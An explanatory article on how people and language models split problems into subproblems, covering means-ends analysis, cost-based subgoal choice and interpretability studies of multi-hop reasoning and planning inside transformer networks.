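# How language models decompose complex tasks, and what shapes their decomposition habits

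## What it means to decompose a task, and how people do it

Decomposing a task means splitting it into smaller tasks whose solutions combine to solve the whole. Someone moving house, for example, books a van, packs the boxes and then loads them. Psychologists have studied this kind of multi-step problem solving since the 1950s. Large language models, which produce text by predicting it one small piece at a time, also solve problems in parts. They are trained on text that people wrote, people's ratings and automatic rewards for correct answers, so they may have picked up human habits of splitting problems, and perhaps some habits that no person has. Telling the two apart requires a fairly exact idea of how people decompose tasks.

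Each of the smaller tasks is a subproblem. Many authors also use the term "subgoal", usually for an intermediate state that the solver wants to reach. For example, having the boxes packed is a subgoal, and packing them is the subproblem. Granularity is how small the parts are. "Pack the kitchen" is a coarse part, and "wrap this glass" is a fine one.

A short word problem illustrates all of this. A baker makes 4 trays of 12 rolls, sells 30 and gives away half the rest. The oven is 7 years old. How many rolls does the baker give away? The baker starts with 48 rolls, has 18 left after the sale, and gives away 9.

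A dependency graph of the problem has a point for each quantity and an arrow from one quantity to another wherever the second needs the first. Arrows run from 4 and 12 to 48, from 48 and 30 to 18, and from 18 to 9. The oven's 7 has no arrows. A solver needs the 48 to calculate the 18 and the 18 to calculate the 9, so this solution has three steps in a fixed order. Leaving out the 7 takes no arithmetic, but it is part of the task, because a solver who uses it gets the wrong answer.

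The same problem can be decomposed into other graphs that also give 9. A solver could halve both numbers first, turning 48 rolls into 24 and 30 into 15, and then subtract. The two halvings don't depend on each other, so this graph branches, whereas the first was a single chain. The granularity can change too. A child might work out 4 × 12 as 40 plus 8, while an adult might do the subtraction and the halving in one step.

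### Where a language model can split a task

A language model reads and writes text as tokens, which are chunks about the size of a short word or a piece of a longer one. The model is a network of layers. Each layer transforms a list of numbers for every token, called activations, and passes the result to the next layer. One run from the input to a prediction of the next token is called a forward pass. Because the number of layers is fixed, a single pass can do only a limited number of steps in sequence, however hard the question. To write a longer text, the model repeats this process, adding each new token to its input.

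Developers train a model in stages. The first, pretraining, produces a base model by adjusting the network's weights, the numbers that determine what each layer computes, so that it gets better at predicting the next token in a huge body of mostly human text. Developers may then train the base model on demonstrations, which are worked solutions for it to imitate. They may also use human feedback, in which people rate or compare outputs and, usually, a second network called the reward model learns from those judgements to score new outputs. Another option is an outcome reward, a score that depends only on the final result. A solution to the baker problem that reaches 9 gets the full outcome reward even if it added the oven's 7 years along the way and then subtracted them, though a human rater would probably mark it down.

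Such a model can split the baker problem within its activations, in the text it writes, or across separate model instances. If it answers "9" at once, any 48 or 18 it computed existed only as activations in the middle layers of the network, and no reader could see them in the text. If it first writes "4 × 12 = 48", later forward passes can use the 48 from the text. Intermediate steps that a model writes before its answer are called a chain of thought. The model can also start a second model instance, called a subagent, ask it how many rolls there are in 4 trays of 12, and get 48 back. The subagent receives only that question, so it has no information about the sale or the oven. Using a subagent would be wasteful for a few trays of rolls, but it might not be for a job such as checking four hundred files.

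### Means-ends analysis

The classic account of how people split problems comes from Allen Newell and Herbert Simon. Their 1961 paper *GPS* presented a computer program, the General Problem Solver, as a simulation of human thought, and their 1972 book *Human Problem Solving* set out the full theory. Their evidence came largely from people who talked aloud while they worked, a method researchers have since used to compare people with language models.

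In this theory, a person who understands a puzzle has a problem space, which consists of a starting state, operators that turn one state into another, and a test for whether a state solves the puzzle. VanLehn (1988), in *Problem Solving and Cognitive Skill Acquisition*, describes means-ends analysis, the most general way of moving through that space, as a loop.

1. Compare the current state with the desired one. If they match, stop.
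2. Pick an operator that would reduce the difference.
3. Check whether the operator applies right now. If some condition for it does not hold, make that condition the new goal and return to step 2. Otherwise apply the operator.
4. Judge whether the new state looks promising, and start again or give up.

The subgoals come from step 3. VanLehn follows a nine-year-old girl, "Cathy", through a river-crossing puzzle. Three men called Large, Medium and Small weigh 200, 120 and 80 pounds, and their boat holds 200. Cathy sent Medium and Small across first, which gets as many men over as the boat allows. She then wanted to send Large, but the boat was on the wrong side, so getting it back became a subgoal and Small sailed it over. Large crossed, Medium brought the boat back for Small, and the two of them crossed together. Twice a man had to sail back across the river, and only the subgoal of returning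 the boat explains those moves.

The parts a solver divides a problem into depend on how they picture it. A sixty-year-old man who heard the same puzzle treated it as arithmetic, dividing 400 pounds of men by 200 pounds a trip, and answered that it would take two trips. When the experimenter asked how the boat got back, he supposed there must be a system of ropes. The parts may also depend on experience. VanLehn reports the hypothesis that experts recognise a familiar type of problem and recall a template for its solution, while novices have to search. If so, someone who has done a hundred baker problems may hardly need to break the next one into subproblems.

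Anderson (1993), in *Problem Solving and Learning*, took means-ends analysis as a general description of how human cognition is organised, but argued that it needed some notion of strength to explain why people's problem solving varies and why it improves with practice. Means-ends analysis also leaves open the more basic question of how people choose subgoals in advance. It produces a subgoal when a solver runs into an obstacle, whereas people often choose one before they start, usually from many possibilities.

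### Choosing subgoals by what they cost

Correa, Ho and colleagues (2023), in *Humans decompose tasks by trading off utility and computational cost*, propose that people choose subgoals that make planning easy while keeping the result good. Their example is a walk from work to a post office. You rarely go there directly, so finding the quickest route takes some thought. But you know how to get to a certain café, and the rest is easy from there. Going by way of the café may make the walk a little longer, but it saves a good deal of planning.

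The framework has three levels, one nested in the next. At the lowest, *action-level planning*, a search algorithm looks for a route from the current place *s* to a subgoal *z*. This costs something twice over, once in the length of the route and once in the time the algorithm runs. Correa and colleagues add the two and put a minus sign in front, taking the average over runs because some algorithms behave partly at random:

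R(s, z) = average of [ − route length − search time ]

The middle level, *subtask-level planning*, strings subgoals together. Let Z be the set of available subgoals and *g* the final destination. From *s*, the planner may head for any member of Z or straight for *g*, and it takes the option with the best total:

V_Z(s, g) = largest value, over z in Z or z = g, of [ R(s, z) + V_Z(z, g) ]

The value of already being at the destination is zero, so the chain comes to an end. The highest level, *task decomposition*, chooses Z itself. Correa and colleagues assume that people rely on one set of subgoals for all their errands in a given environment. The value of a set is therefore its average over all errands, each weighted by its probability *p*:

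V(Z) = sum over all s and g of [ p(s, g) × V_Z(s, g) ]

The best decomposition is the set of subgoals with the highest V(Z). *Resource-rational Task Decomposition to Minimize Planning Costs* (Correa, Ho and colleagues, 2020), which presents an earlier version of the framework, gives the example of a downtown train station. The station is a good subgoal because it lies on or near many good routes, while a friend's home across town helps only when you are visiting that friend.

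An open grid makes the arithmetic easy to follow. Suppose that a solver can move up, down, left or right, and that the goal is 8 steps away. Breadth-first search looks at every cell one step from the start, then every cell two steps away, and so on until it hits the goal. An open grid has 4k cells at a distance of exactly k steps, so the number of cells within d steps, including the start, is

1 + 4(1 + 2 + … + d) = 2d² + 2d + 1

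For d = 8, that makes 145 cells, though the search may stop a little earlier if it reaches the goal before finishing the outermost ring. With a subgoal at the midpoint, the solver runs two searches to a distance of 4, which cover up to 41 cells each, or 82 in all. The route is 8 steps long either way, so the total value rises from −153 to −90. A bad subgoal lowers the value. If the solver first had to go 4 steps in the opposite direction, the searches would cover up to 354 cells and the route would be 16 steps long. The planner can avoid this because the formula always lets it skip the subgoals and head straight for *g*.

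The 2020 paper reports counts from an actual grid of this kind. Breadth-first search visited 49 cells without a subgoal and 26 with the best single subgoal. With A*, an algorithm that uses an estimate of the remaining distance to look at promising cells first, the count fell from 28 to 13.

A random walk, which moves to a random neighbouring cell at each step until it happens upon its target, gains nothing from a subgoal. *Humans decompose tasks by trading off utility and computational cost*, a 2022 preprint by Correa, Ho and colleagues, explains why. The expected number of steps from the start *s* to a subgoal *z* plus the expected number from *z* to the goal *g* is never less than the expected number from *s* to *g*, and the two are equal only if every route from *s* to *g* runs through *z*. On an open grid many routes miss the midpoint, so a walker that has to reach it first will often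 pass through the goal and have to keep going.

The formula can rank sets of subgoals of a given size, but it gives little guidance on how finely to split a task. Finer splits keep reducing the search in the grid, where four searches to a distance of 2 cover up to 52 cells and eight searches to a distance of 1 cover up to 40. V(Z) includes the time for searching between subgoals but has no term for the work of choosing among them, so with an algorithm such as breadth-first search, adding a subgoal to Z can never lower the score. Correa and colleagues mostly apply the formula to single subgoals, and they acknowledge that finding the best decomposition by brute force would take more computation than solving the task. If people come close to the best choice, they must have a way of finding it that takes less computation.

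### What 806 people chose

To compare their framework with its rivals, Correa and colleagues used graphs, which are sets of places with links between some of them. They calculated which places each theory predicts as subgoals in all 11,117 connected graphs of eight places. One rival, from Solway and colleagues in 2014, divides a graph in the way that gives the shortest description of the best routes. Another, from Tomov and colleagues in 2020, infers regions that have many links inside them and few between them. Other rivals are simple rules of thumb, such as degree centrality, which counts a place's neighbours, and betweenness centrality, which measures how often a place lies on the shortest paths between other places, averaged over all starts and destinations.

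The framework's predictions depended on the search algorithm. They resembled degree centrality with a random walk and came close to betweenness centrality with iterative deepening. Iterative deepening searches each path to a limit of one step, then starts over with a limit of two, then three, and so on. It searches the same steps many times but stores only the current path, and it resembles a strategy that the psychologist Adriaan de Groot found in chess players.

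The researchers drew 30 graphs at random from the 1,676 that suited their design. Of the people they recruited online, 952 finished, and 806 of those navigated efficiently enough to pass an exclusion rule set in advance. Each person learned one graph by travelling between its places, which appeared as icons at random positions on a circle so that distance on the screen didn't reflect distance in the graph. During a trip, participants could see only the links from their current place. Afterwards they answered questions about 10 trips, choosing a place they would visit along the way (the implicit question) and saying which place they would set as a subgoal (the explicit question).

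The table shows how well several accounts fit the answers, measured by likelihood-ratio statistics against random choice. A larger number means a better fit.

| Account | Explicit question | Implicit question |
|---|---|---|
| Betweenness centrality | 5,598 | 4,666 |
| Planning cost, iterative deepening | 5,183 | 3,941 |
| Planning cost, breadth-first search | 4,413 | 3,403 |
| Solway and colleagues | 3,930 | 3,073 |
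| Tomov and colleagues | 3,679 | 3,056 |
| How often the person had visited each place | 3,223 | 2,673 |
| Degree centrality | 2,534 | 1,923 |
| Planning cost, random walk | 687 | 1,822 |

Among the normative accounts, which derive subgoals from what a decomposition is for, planning cost with iterative deepening fits the data best. Betweenness centrality, a rule of thumb, fits better still, and Correa and colleagues suggest that people may use something like it as a stand-in for the full cost calculation. The account in the bottom row is also based on planning cost, so the data favour planning cost only for a certain kind of solver, and nobody has established which search algorithm people use. The researchers preregistered only the comparison between iterative deepening and Solway and colleagues' account, so the finding that betweenness centrality fits best did not come from a preregistered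 test.

All of this evidence comes from people's reports, which were only partly related to their behaviour. People who named a subgoal more often had also taken shorter routes, though the correlation was modest (r = −0.29). Where several routes were equally short, the route a person had taken agreed with the subgoal they later named 75.4% of the time on the explicit question, against 70.5% for a random choice among those routes, a small but reliable difference. The paper suggests that the delay of some minutes between travelling and answering weakened the relationship. The instructions also told participants that setting subgoals might help, so the experiment is better evidence about which subgoals people pick than about whether they would pick any unprompted.

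One earlier result goes against the framework. In an experiment by Solway and colleagues, people had to place a bus stop where it would be most useful for deliveries, and they overwhelmingly chose a bottleneck, a place that joins two otherwise separate parts of the graph. When Correa and colleagues ran their 2020 model on that graph with breadth-first search, no subgoal did better than planning without one. Their explanation, which may be right but came after the result, is that choosing a bus stop might involve a different process from planning a route.

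How people could arrive at something like betweenness centrality is also unclear, since calculating it exactly means finding the shortest paths between all pairs of places. Li and McClelland (2025), in *Learning to Decompose*, tested whether the preference could be just a by-product of practice. They trained small transformers, the type of network behind today's language models, on the same 30 graphs and some larger ones. Each place was a token, and the network had to predict a shortest path one token at a time. Networks with only two layers got the whole path right on about 80% of the trips held back from training. When several paths were equally short, these networks favoured the ones through places of high betweenness, although the training had presented all the shortest paths for a trip equally often. Networks trained on random paths, or on paths that visit every place once, did not show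 this preference.

So a solver can learn to prefer the same places as people without searching or calculating how much effort each option would take when it chooses. Li and McClelland call the effects small, and the result doesn't justify concluding that people learn in the same way. The networks trained on the eight-place graphs for about 30,000 rounds of 128 examples each, while Correa and colleagues' participants made 60 practice trips. The result does show that choosing subgoals as people do is weak evidence of a human-like process.

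The best way to split a task can depend on how the solver searches, as the Tower of Hanoi shows. The puzzle is to move a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. Correa and colleagues calculated the best three subgoals for two search algorithms. For breadth-first search, the best set was one bottleneck state and two of its neighbours. For A*, which used an estimate of how far each arrangement of disks was from the target, it was three bottlenecks at equal distances from one another.

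The best way to split up the baker's problem also depends on whether the solver has pen and paper. With them, a person can write down the 48 in a second and doesn't need to remember it. Without them, a person has to remember the 48 while subtracting 30, and may do better to halve early and work with smaller numbers. Correa and colleagues' formula measures only search time, though they note that it could include memory. A language model uses layers and tokens, so a decomposition that suits a person may not suit a model.

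## Subproblems solved inside the network before any text appears

A model that answers the baker problem with only "9" may have worked out 48 and then 18 in its activations during a single forward pass. It may also have reached 9 some other way, perhaps because small whole numbers are common answers to such questions. The text is the same in both cases, so researchers have to read the activations, or change them and see what happens to the answer.

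Much of this research uses questions about facts instead of sums, because the middle answer is then a name that researchers can search for.

### Two facts in a row

In *Hopping Too Late*, Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024) gave models sentences to complete, such as "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is". This one takes two lookups, called hops, from the song to John Lennon and from Lennon to Yoko Ono. Lennon, whom the sentence never names, is the bridge entity, and 48 and 18 have the same role in the baker problem. The researchers built 82,020 such sentences from Wikidata, a public database of facts, and tested six open models with between 32 and 80 layers. They dropped any sentence that a model could complete correctly with a piece missing, such as "The spouse of Imagine is".

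To look for Lennon, they needed a way to read a layer's activations, the list of numbers it holds for each token. Every layer adds two results to this list. One comes from attention, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and the other from a feed-forward block, which works on each token separately. If h(l) is the list after layer l, then

h(l) = h(l − 1) + attention output(l) + feed-forward output(l)

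After the last layer, the model converts its activations, a list of numbers, into probabilities for the next token. A tool called LogitLens applies the same conversion to the activations from an earlier layer, as if the network ended there. If "Lennon" gets a high probability at layer 10, the activations at that layer already point towards the name.

LogitLens can miss information that early layers hold in some other form, so Biran and colleagues relied mainly on a second tool, Patchscopes. They copied the activations for one token of the question into another run of the same model. The prompt in that run describes Syria, Leonardo DiCaprio and Samsung in turn and ends with a placeholder. The copied activations replace the placeholder's. If the model goes on to describe John Lennon, the name must have come from the copied activations, because nothing in the prompt refers to him. Copying activations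 from one run or layer into another is known as patching.

On the questions that the models answered correctly, Patchscopes recovered the bridge entity from the end of the first lookup (the word "Imagine") in 46% to 75% of cases, depending on the model. It recovered the final answer from the last word of the question in 71% to 86%. The bridge entity became readable in earlier layers than the final answer. In LLaMA 2 13B, which has 40 layers, this happened at around layer 8 on average for the bridge entity and around layer 17 for the final answer.

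All of this shows only that the information is there. A network could hold "Lennon" in its activations and still get to "Yoko Ono" by another route. *Internal Chain-of-Thought* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2025) summarizes one of the first papers on the subject, by Sohee Yang and others (2024), as finding that models often recall the intermediate entity reliably but use it inconsistently. To test for use, Biran and colleagues blocked the last word's attention to "Imagine" for seven layers at a time and checked whether the answer changed. They found important information passing between the two positions, mostly in the middle layers, in 71% to 97% of cases. But those figures include any case in which at least one of three tests was positive, and two of the tests only read activations, so they don't cleanly measure how often the first lookup feeds the second.

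### When the first answer comes too late

A network stores facts in its weights, and each layer has its own weights. Suppose a network is asked who the singer of "Imagine" married, and it first identifies John Lennon, then looks up his wife, Yoko Ono. The second lookup works only if the layers that store the fact about his wife come after the layer where the network identifies Lennon. A person who is slow to identify the singer can still recall his wife afterward, but a network may identify Lennon only after the pass has gone by the layers that could have done the second lookup.

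Biran and colleagues proposed that models often fail a two-step question, even after answering both of its single-fact questions correctly, because the first lookup happens too late in the network. In Llama 3 8B, the bridge (the answer to the first lookup) first became readable at layer 11.9 on average in the failures and at layer 8.9 in the successes. But in LLaMA 2 13B and Pythia 6.9B it became readable slightly earlier in the failures, so the timing of the first lookup can't be the whole explanation.

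In a more direct test, called back-patching, they recorded a token's activations at a late layer, then ran the same question again with those activations inserted at an earlier layer, so that the layers in between could process them again. This produced the right answer for 32% to 66% of the questions the models had failed. Because the weights were unchanged, the network already had the knowledge it needed in those cases but had not used it in time.

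The percentages are high partly because they count a question as repaired if any pair of layers worked. A 32-layer model has 496 possible pairs, and nobody knows in advance which one to choose. Biran and colleagues acknowledge that the method isn't practical for answering questions. It is more useful as evidence about what causes the failures, because even several hundred attempts are unlikely to turn a wrong name into exactly the right one by accident.

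The baker problem might fail in the same way. Suppose the 48 is ready only at layer 25 of 32, but the layers best at subtraction are 15 to 20. Then the model could answer "4 × 12" and "48 − 30" correctly when asked separately and still get the whole problem wrong.

*Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) reports that models answer new two-step questions reliably when the second lookup stays within the distribution of their training data, but fail when it falls outside, even though they get the individual facts right. As a remedy, it proposes a looped architecture, which passes activations through the same layers more than once. This resembles back-patching, except that the repetition is built into the network instead of added by a researcher.

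### Shortcuts that look like two steps

A correct answer to a two-step question is weak evidence that a model took both steps. Scarlett Johansson was born in 1984, when the United States hosted the Summer Olympics. A model asked which country hosted the Games the year she was born can answer correctly without retrieving the year. Her name often appears near "United States" in text, and "United States" is a good guess for many questions that ask for a country.

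Yang, Kassner and colleagues (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, found that 85% of the questions in an earlier test set were open to these kinds of shortcuts. To build their own test, SOCRATES, they searched 4.8 billion public documents as a stand-in for training data, which most developers keep private. They kept only questions whose starting point and answer never appeared in the same document. They then measured how often a model that got both single facts right also answered the two-step question correctly without writing down the middle answer.

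When 41 models had to answer without writing out the intermediate step, their success depended heavily on what the intermediate answer was. The best models succeeded more than 80% of the time when it was a country, but only about 6% of the time when it was a year. Larger models did only slightly better than smaller ones. When the models wrote out the intermediate step, they did much better, and the type of intermediate answer mattered much less.

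The 80% figure comes from a small, narrow set of questions. Of the 7,232 questions in SOCRATES, 6,975 have a year as the intermediate answer and only 166 have a country, and 123 of those 166 ask for a national anthem. The result is good evidence that models can combine two facts they have probably never seen together, but it is a poor guide to how often they do so in general. The models tested are also from 2024 or earlier.

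A similar check for the baker problem would be to change its numbers and see whether the answer changes to match. This would rule out a memorised "9", but it would not show whether the network calculated 48 and then 18, halved everything first, or used a method no person would recognise. To find that out, researchers have to change the intermediate quantity inside the network.

### Swapping Texas for California

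*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) reports such a change in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that Anthropic released in October 2024. The prompt asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, and the model completed it with "Austin". A person would reach that answer by first identifying the state as Texas.

Individual neurons are hard to interpret because one neuron often responds to many unrelated things. Lindsey and colleagues therefore trained a replacement model, which approximates the network's feed-forward blocks with 30 million units called features. Many features respond to a single recognisable concept, such as Texas. For a given prompt, the researchers drew an attribution graph, in which the points are active features and the arrows show how they influence one another. *Circuit Tracing*, a companion paper, describes the method.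 The researchers grouped related features by hand and labelled each group.

In the Dallas graph, a group for Dallas fed a group for Texas, and the Texas group together with "capital" fed a group that promoted the word "Austin". The graph also contained a shortcut to the answer, so the two-step path and the shortcut both contributed to the output for this prompt.

A graph of the replacement model is only a hypothesis about Claude 3.5 Haiku, so the researchers tested it by changing activations in Claude 3.5 Haiku itself. When they suppressed the Dallas features, the Texas features weakened while the features for naming a capital hardly changed, and the model named other state capitals. When they suppressed the features for naming a capital, it produced words that weren't capitals.

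The researchers then replaced the middle step. They took the California features from a matching prompt about Oakland, and in the Dallas prompt they turned the Texas features down and the California features up. The model answered "Sacramento". The prompt still contained "Dallas", so the later layers must have been working from the state that the researchers put in. Swaps with places that weren't American states also changed the answer, but some needed a stronger intervention.

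Replacing activations can establish more than reading them can. In the baker problem, a researcher would find the activations that represent 48 rolls and replace them with those for 50. If the rest of the calculation uses them, the answer should change to 10, because 50 − 30 is 20 and half of that is 10. Replacing the oven's 7 with an 8 should not change the answer.

Lindsey and colleagues studied a small problem of this kind, (4 + 5) × 3, which Claude 3.5 Haiku correctly completed with 27. In the attribution graph, the features for 4 + 5 pushed the model towards writing "9". Other features, which responded to the type of expression, indicated that a multiplication was still to come, and the 9 also fed into the circuits for that multiplication. So the network has to compute the intermediate result and avoid giving it as the final answer, a mistake that a careless solver of the baker problem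 might make by writing 18. Lindsey and colleagues describe this graph as suggestive of a general strategy, a weaker claim than the one they make for Dallas.

"On the Biology of a Large Language Model" reports that its method gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts tried, and its published examples are the successes. Some of the agreement between graph and intervention is automatic. The technique holds activations fixed up to a chosen layer, so effects on features before that layer are bound to match the graph. The paper treats effects on the model's output as the most important evidence, and the intervention that made the model answer "Sacramento" is evidence of that sort. This result shows that Claude 3.5 Haiku can decompose a question in a single pass, but not that it usually does.

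### Longer chains

The order of Texas first and Austin second may not hold when there are more steps. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Layer-Order Inversion*, applied Patchscopes to questions with up to four hops in GPT-J (6 billion weights) and Llama 3 8B. On two-hop questions, the expected order held. In Llama 3 8B, the bridge entity became readable at layer 4.6 on average and the final answer at layer 10.1. On four-hop questions the order reversed, with the first bridge entity at layer 5.6 and the final answer at layer 4.2, which could not happen if each step had to wait for the one before.

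These averages make the result look more consistent than it is. GPT-J kept the usual order on four-hop questions, with averages of 5.4 and 9.5, but it correctly answered both the full question and all its single facts in only 42 cases. Patchscopes is also unreliable in the earliest layers, where the inversion appears. Liu and colleagues still found the inversion in Llama 3 8B after filtering out the noisier readings.

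Liu and colleagues propose that the early layers recall many loosely associated facts at once, including possible final answers, and that attention in the deeper layers then selects the relevant one. For example, a question that mentions a spouse, a birthplace and a national anthem narrows down the possible answers before the network has identified anyone. The researchers compare this early recall to intuition because it may influence the final answer without being part of a chain of steps.

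One experiment tested whether models use an answer that can be read from their activations early on. It added random noise to the representation of the question's subject, then copied the resulting activations, one position and layer at a time, into a clean run. The more this lowered the probability of the right answer, the more the model had depended on the activation that was replaced. In GPT-J, corrupting the early layers at the end of the question lowered the probability more than corrupting them at the subject. In Llama 3 8B, it lowered the probability much less. The answer was readable earliest in Llama 3 8B, yet that model seemed to rely least on reading it early, so finding information in a model's activations doesn't establish that the model uses it.

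The baker problem has three steps, so 9 might become readable before 18 in some models. An intermediate result is less likely to appear early in arithmetic than in factual questions, though, because text doesn't associate "trays" and "rolls" with 9 the way it associates a country with its anthem.

It is also unclear what counts as one step. The survey *Opening the Black Box* (2026) reports that the network processes even a question about a single fact in several stages at different layers. It first builds up information about the entity and extracts an attribute, then does the same for the relation. If this is right, a "hop" is a unit researchers chose because it makes sense to people, and the network may work in smaller steps.

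### Composite instructions

When a task combines facts, a model might have learned something about the combination during training, so Yang, Li and colleagues used made-up combinations of tasks instead. One of their 15 two-step tasks is to find the opposite of a word and capitalise it, so that "fast" becomes "Slow". Another is to take the last item in a list and give its first letter. Each prompt contained five examples with only the final outputs and no description of the task, so the model had to infer both steps. They tested four models with between 3 and 8 billion weights.

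Their first method, context masking, stops the model from attending to the examples from a chosen layer onwards, so it has to work with whatever it has already extracted. If masking starts at the first layer, the model can't tell what the task is, and if it starts very late, nothing changes. When masking started at a fairly early layer, the models tended to give a half-finished answer such as "slow", with the opposite found but no capital letter. When it started at a later layer, they gave "Slow". Accuracy on the half-finished answer falls as accuracy on the full answer rises, so the two curves cross in an X. If the models had picked up both steps together, the half-finished stage should not have appeared.

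For the baker problem, the method would start with five solved problems of the same form, each showing only its answer, and a sixth to solve. If the model answered "18" with early masking and "9" with late masking, then halving, the final step in the examples, would be the last step it learned from them.

Masking reveals when the network has extracted a rule from the examples. It doesn't reveal whether the rule exists as a separate, reusable part. To find out, Yang, Li and colleagues averaged the activations at the last token over 100 prompts for a two-step task. They inserted this average into prompts that gave the model a word and no examples, and checked how well the model performed each step on its own. Their score is

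strength = (accuracy with the inserted activations − accuracy without examples) ÷ (accuracy with examples − accuracy without examples)

A strength of 1 means that the inserted numbers work as well as a full set of examples, and 0 means they are useless. For Llama 3.1 8B, the average over six representative tasks was 0.66, but in all six, one step scored between 0.88 and 1.01 and the other only between 0.24 and 0.49. For "Slow", finding the opposite scored 0.92 and capitalising scored 0.24. These scores come from whichever layer worked best for each step. The method therefore gives good evidence that one of the two steps exists as a reusable part, and much weaker evidence for the other. Yang, Li and colleagues suggest that the weaker step may be more closely tied to the result of the step before it.

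Evidence that the network carries out the steps in order comes from LogitLens. In the middle layers, the half-finished answer ranked high among the possible next tokens, and a few layers later the full answer overtook it. This is consistent with two steps in sequence, but LogitLens reads the network's internal states without changing them, so the evidence is more like Biran's results on Lennon than the swap of Texas for California. A direct test would replace "slow" in the middle layers with another word, such as "cold", and check whether the model wrote "Cold".

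They also tried a more realistic benchmark called TRACE, whose prompts combine a request, such as an introduction to Beijing, with constraints, such as a particular format. They tested one model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, on 69 of the prompts and masked only the constraints. DeepSeek-V3 scored the answers from 0 to 10. Scores for following the output format rose sharply when masking started between layers 17 and 20, while scores for content to include and for tone and style rose gradually.

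The paper presents this as the same sequential pattern in a practical setting, but only the masking experiment carried over. The constraints also don't depend on one another, since a writer can choose a text's file format without first settling its tone. The result shows that a model absorbs different constraints at different depths, which is weaker than showing that it solves one subproblem and passes the result to the next. Yang, Li and colleagues acknowledge that the pattern is easiest to see when the two steps are very different in kind, as they designed theirs to be, and that larger models may behave differently.

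### Planning a line before writing it

In the experiments so far, the model wrote only a short answer. A model that writes a long text, one pass per token, could in principle choose each token without planning ahead. To aim for a particular later word or sentence, it would need activations that contain information about text it hasn't written yet.

Lindsey and colleagues looked for signs that Claude 3.5 Haiku picks a rhyme before it writes the line. They gave it the first line of a poem, about a man who saw a carrot and had to "grab it", and it wrote a second line ending in "rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before the first word of the second line. These features also affected words earlier in the line. For example, the "rabbit" features contributed to the choice of "like", which set up a comparison with a starving rabbit.

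To test whether these features mattered, the researchers suppressed them and inserted others at the line break. When they inserted the feature for "rabbit" or "green" in a random sample of 25 poems, the model ended its line with that word in 70% of cases and usually rebuilt the rest of the line to fit. The same change at any other token had no effect on the ending. This is causal evidence that the model had selected a subgoal in advance. The researchers found features for a planned word in only about half of the poems they examined. They could not tell whether the model had not planned ahead in the other poems or their tool had missed the planned words.

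### Planning a solution before writing it

The most detailed evidence about planning in mathematics comes from much smaller networks. In *Physics of Language Models*, Ye, Xu and colleagues (2024) trained a 12-layer network from scratch on artificial school math problems so that they could control everything it learned from. Each problem states in random order how quantities depend on one another, then asks about one of them. The training solutions work through only the steps the question requires. All arithmetic is modulo 23, so numbers start again from 0 after 22 (48 becomes 2, for example) and no calculation involves large numbers.

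After training on problems with up to 21 operations, the network solved 84% of problems with 32 operations. On problems like the training ones, it almost never included an unnecessary step. Calculating every quantity would give the same answer in a longer text, but to write the shortest solution, the network has to identify which quantities it needs before it calculates any of them.

Ye and colleagues used probes to locate this information. They cut off the text at a chosen point, added the name of a quantity between two markers, and trained a linear classifier on the last layer's activations to answer a yes-or-no question about that quantity or give its value. They kept the network's weights fixed except for a small adjustment to how it reads its input, which was needed because the markers were new.

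The table lists the six probes and how each would apply to the baker problem once the solution has reached 48. To add another irrelevant quantity, suppose the bakery's mixer is twice as old as its oven. Each stated number gets its own line in these artificial solutions, so the oven's age counts as something the network could "compute".

| Probe | What it reads | In the baker problem, after 48 |
|---|---|---|
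| Known | Whether the solution has computed the quantity yet | Yes for the rolls baked, no for the rolls left |
| Value | The number itself, or "not yet" | 48 for the rolls baked, "not yet" for the rolls left |
| Can be computed next | Whether everything it depends on is already there | Yes for the rolls left and the oven's age, no for the rolls given away |
| Necessary | Whether the final answer requires it | Yes for the rolls left, no for the oven's age |
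| Necessary and next | Both of the last two | Yes for the rolls left only |
| Depends on | Whether one quantity depends on another | Yes for the rolls given away and the trays, and for the mixer's age and the oven's |

High probe accuracy can be misleading for two reasons. First, the classifier can learn to do the task itself, in which case its success isn't evidence about the network. To rule this out, Ye and colleagues ran the same probes on a network with random weights, where the probes did much worse. Second, a probe can look accurate because one answer is common. A classifier that always answered "no" would be right 83% of the time about dependencies and 92% about "necessary and next", so Ye and colleagues reported accuracy separately for the true and false cases.

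On problems similar to those in training, the "necessary" probe was more than 99% accurate at the end of the question, before the network had written any of the solution. Ye and colleagues compare this to a person who works backwards from the question and lists what they need, though a person would usually do it on paper. In the baker problem, the list would contain the trays, the rolls per tray, the rolls baked and the rolls left, but not the oven.

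The probe for dependencies was also about 98% to 99% accurate even for quantities that had no bearing on the question. In the baker example, the network's activations contained the fact that the mixer's age depends on the oven's, although the question involved neither age and the training solutions never included such irrelevant facts. Ye and colleagues call this very different from human behaviour, because people start from the question and tend to overlook whatever it doesn't require.

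A network might work out every dependency in advance because it processes the text in order, and when the question comes last, any of the quantities could turn out to matter. But the probe was just as accurate when the question came first, so this can't be the whole explanation. The comparison with people has weaker support, because it relies on a general account of how they solve problems and not on tests of people with these particular ones. A person who had read the statements but not yet the question might well start working out the dependencies too.

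Ye and colleagues did not change any activations, so their evidence that the network uses these quantities is indirect and comes from its mistakes. When they replaced the question in a problem with a randomly chosen one, the network sometimes included steps that the answer didn't require. For those steps, the "necessary" probe was right only 17% to 49% of the time, against about 90% or more overall. The activations usually marked a useless quantity as necessary, and the network then wrote a step for it. Similarly, at the first mistake in wrong solutions, the activations often marked a quantity as ready when something it depended on was still missing. An error in the text could therefore begin in a plan that was wrong before the first word. This links the probes to behaviour more closely than accuracy alone could, but the same fault might cause both the wrong reading and the wrong step.

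The number of layers seems to limit how far ahead such a plan can reach. A network with 16 narrow layers solved longer problems than one with 4 wide layers, although the wide one had about twice as many weights. When Ye and colleagues applied the "necessary" probe layer by layer, lower layers identified quantities close to the question, and only higher layers identified those further away. In the baker problem, the network would identify the rolls left first, then the rolls baked, then the trays. It appears to work backwards through the dependency graph from lower to higher layers, although one layer may cover more than one step. Ye and colleagues add that a network would no longer need this depth if its training solutions spelled out the backward reasoning, because it could then write down the required quantities before calculating anything.

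## Why writing out intermediate steps helps, and when it hurts

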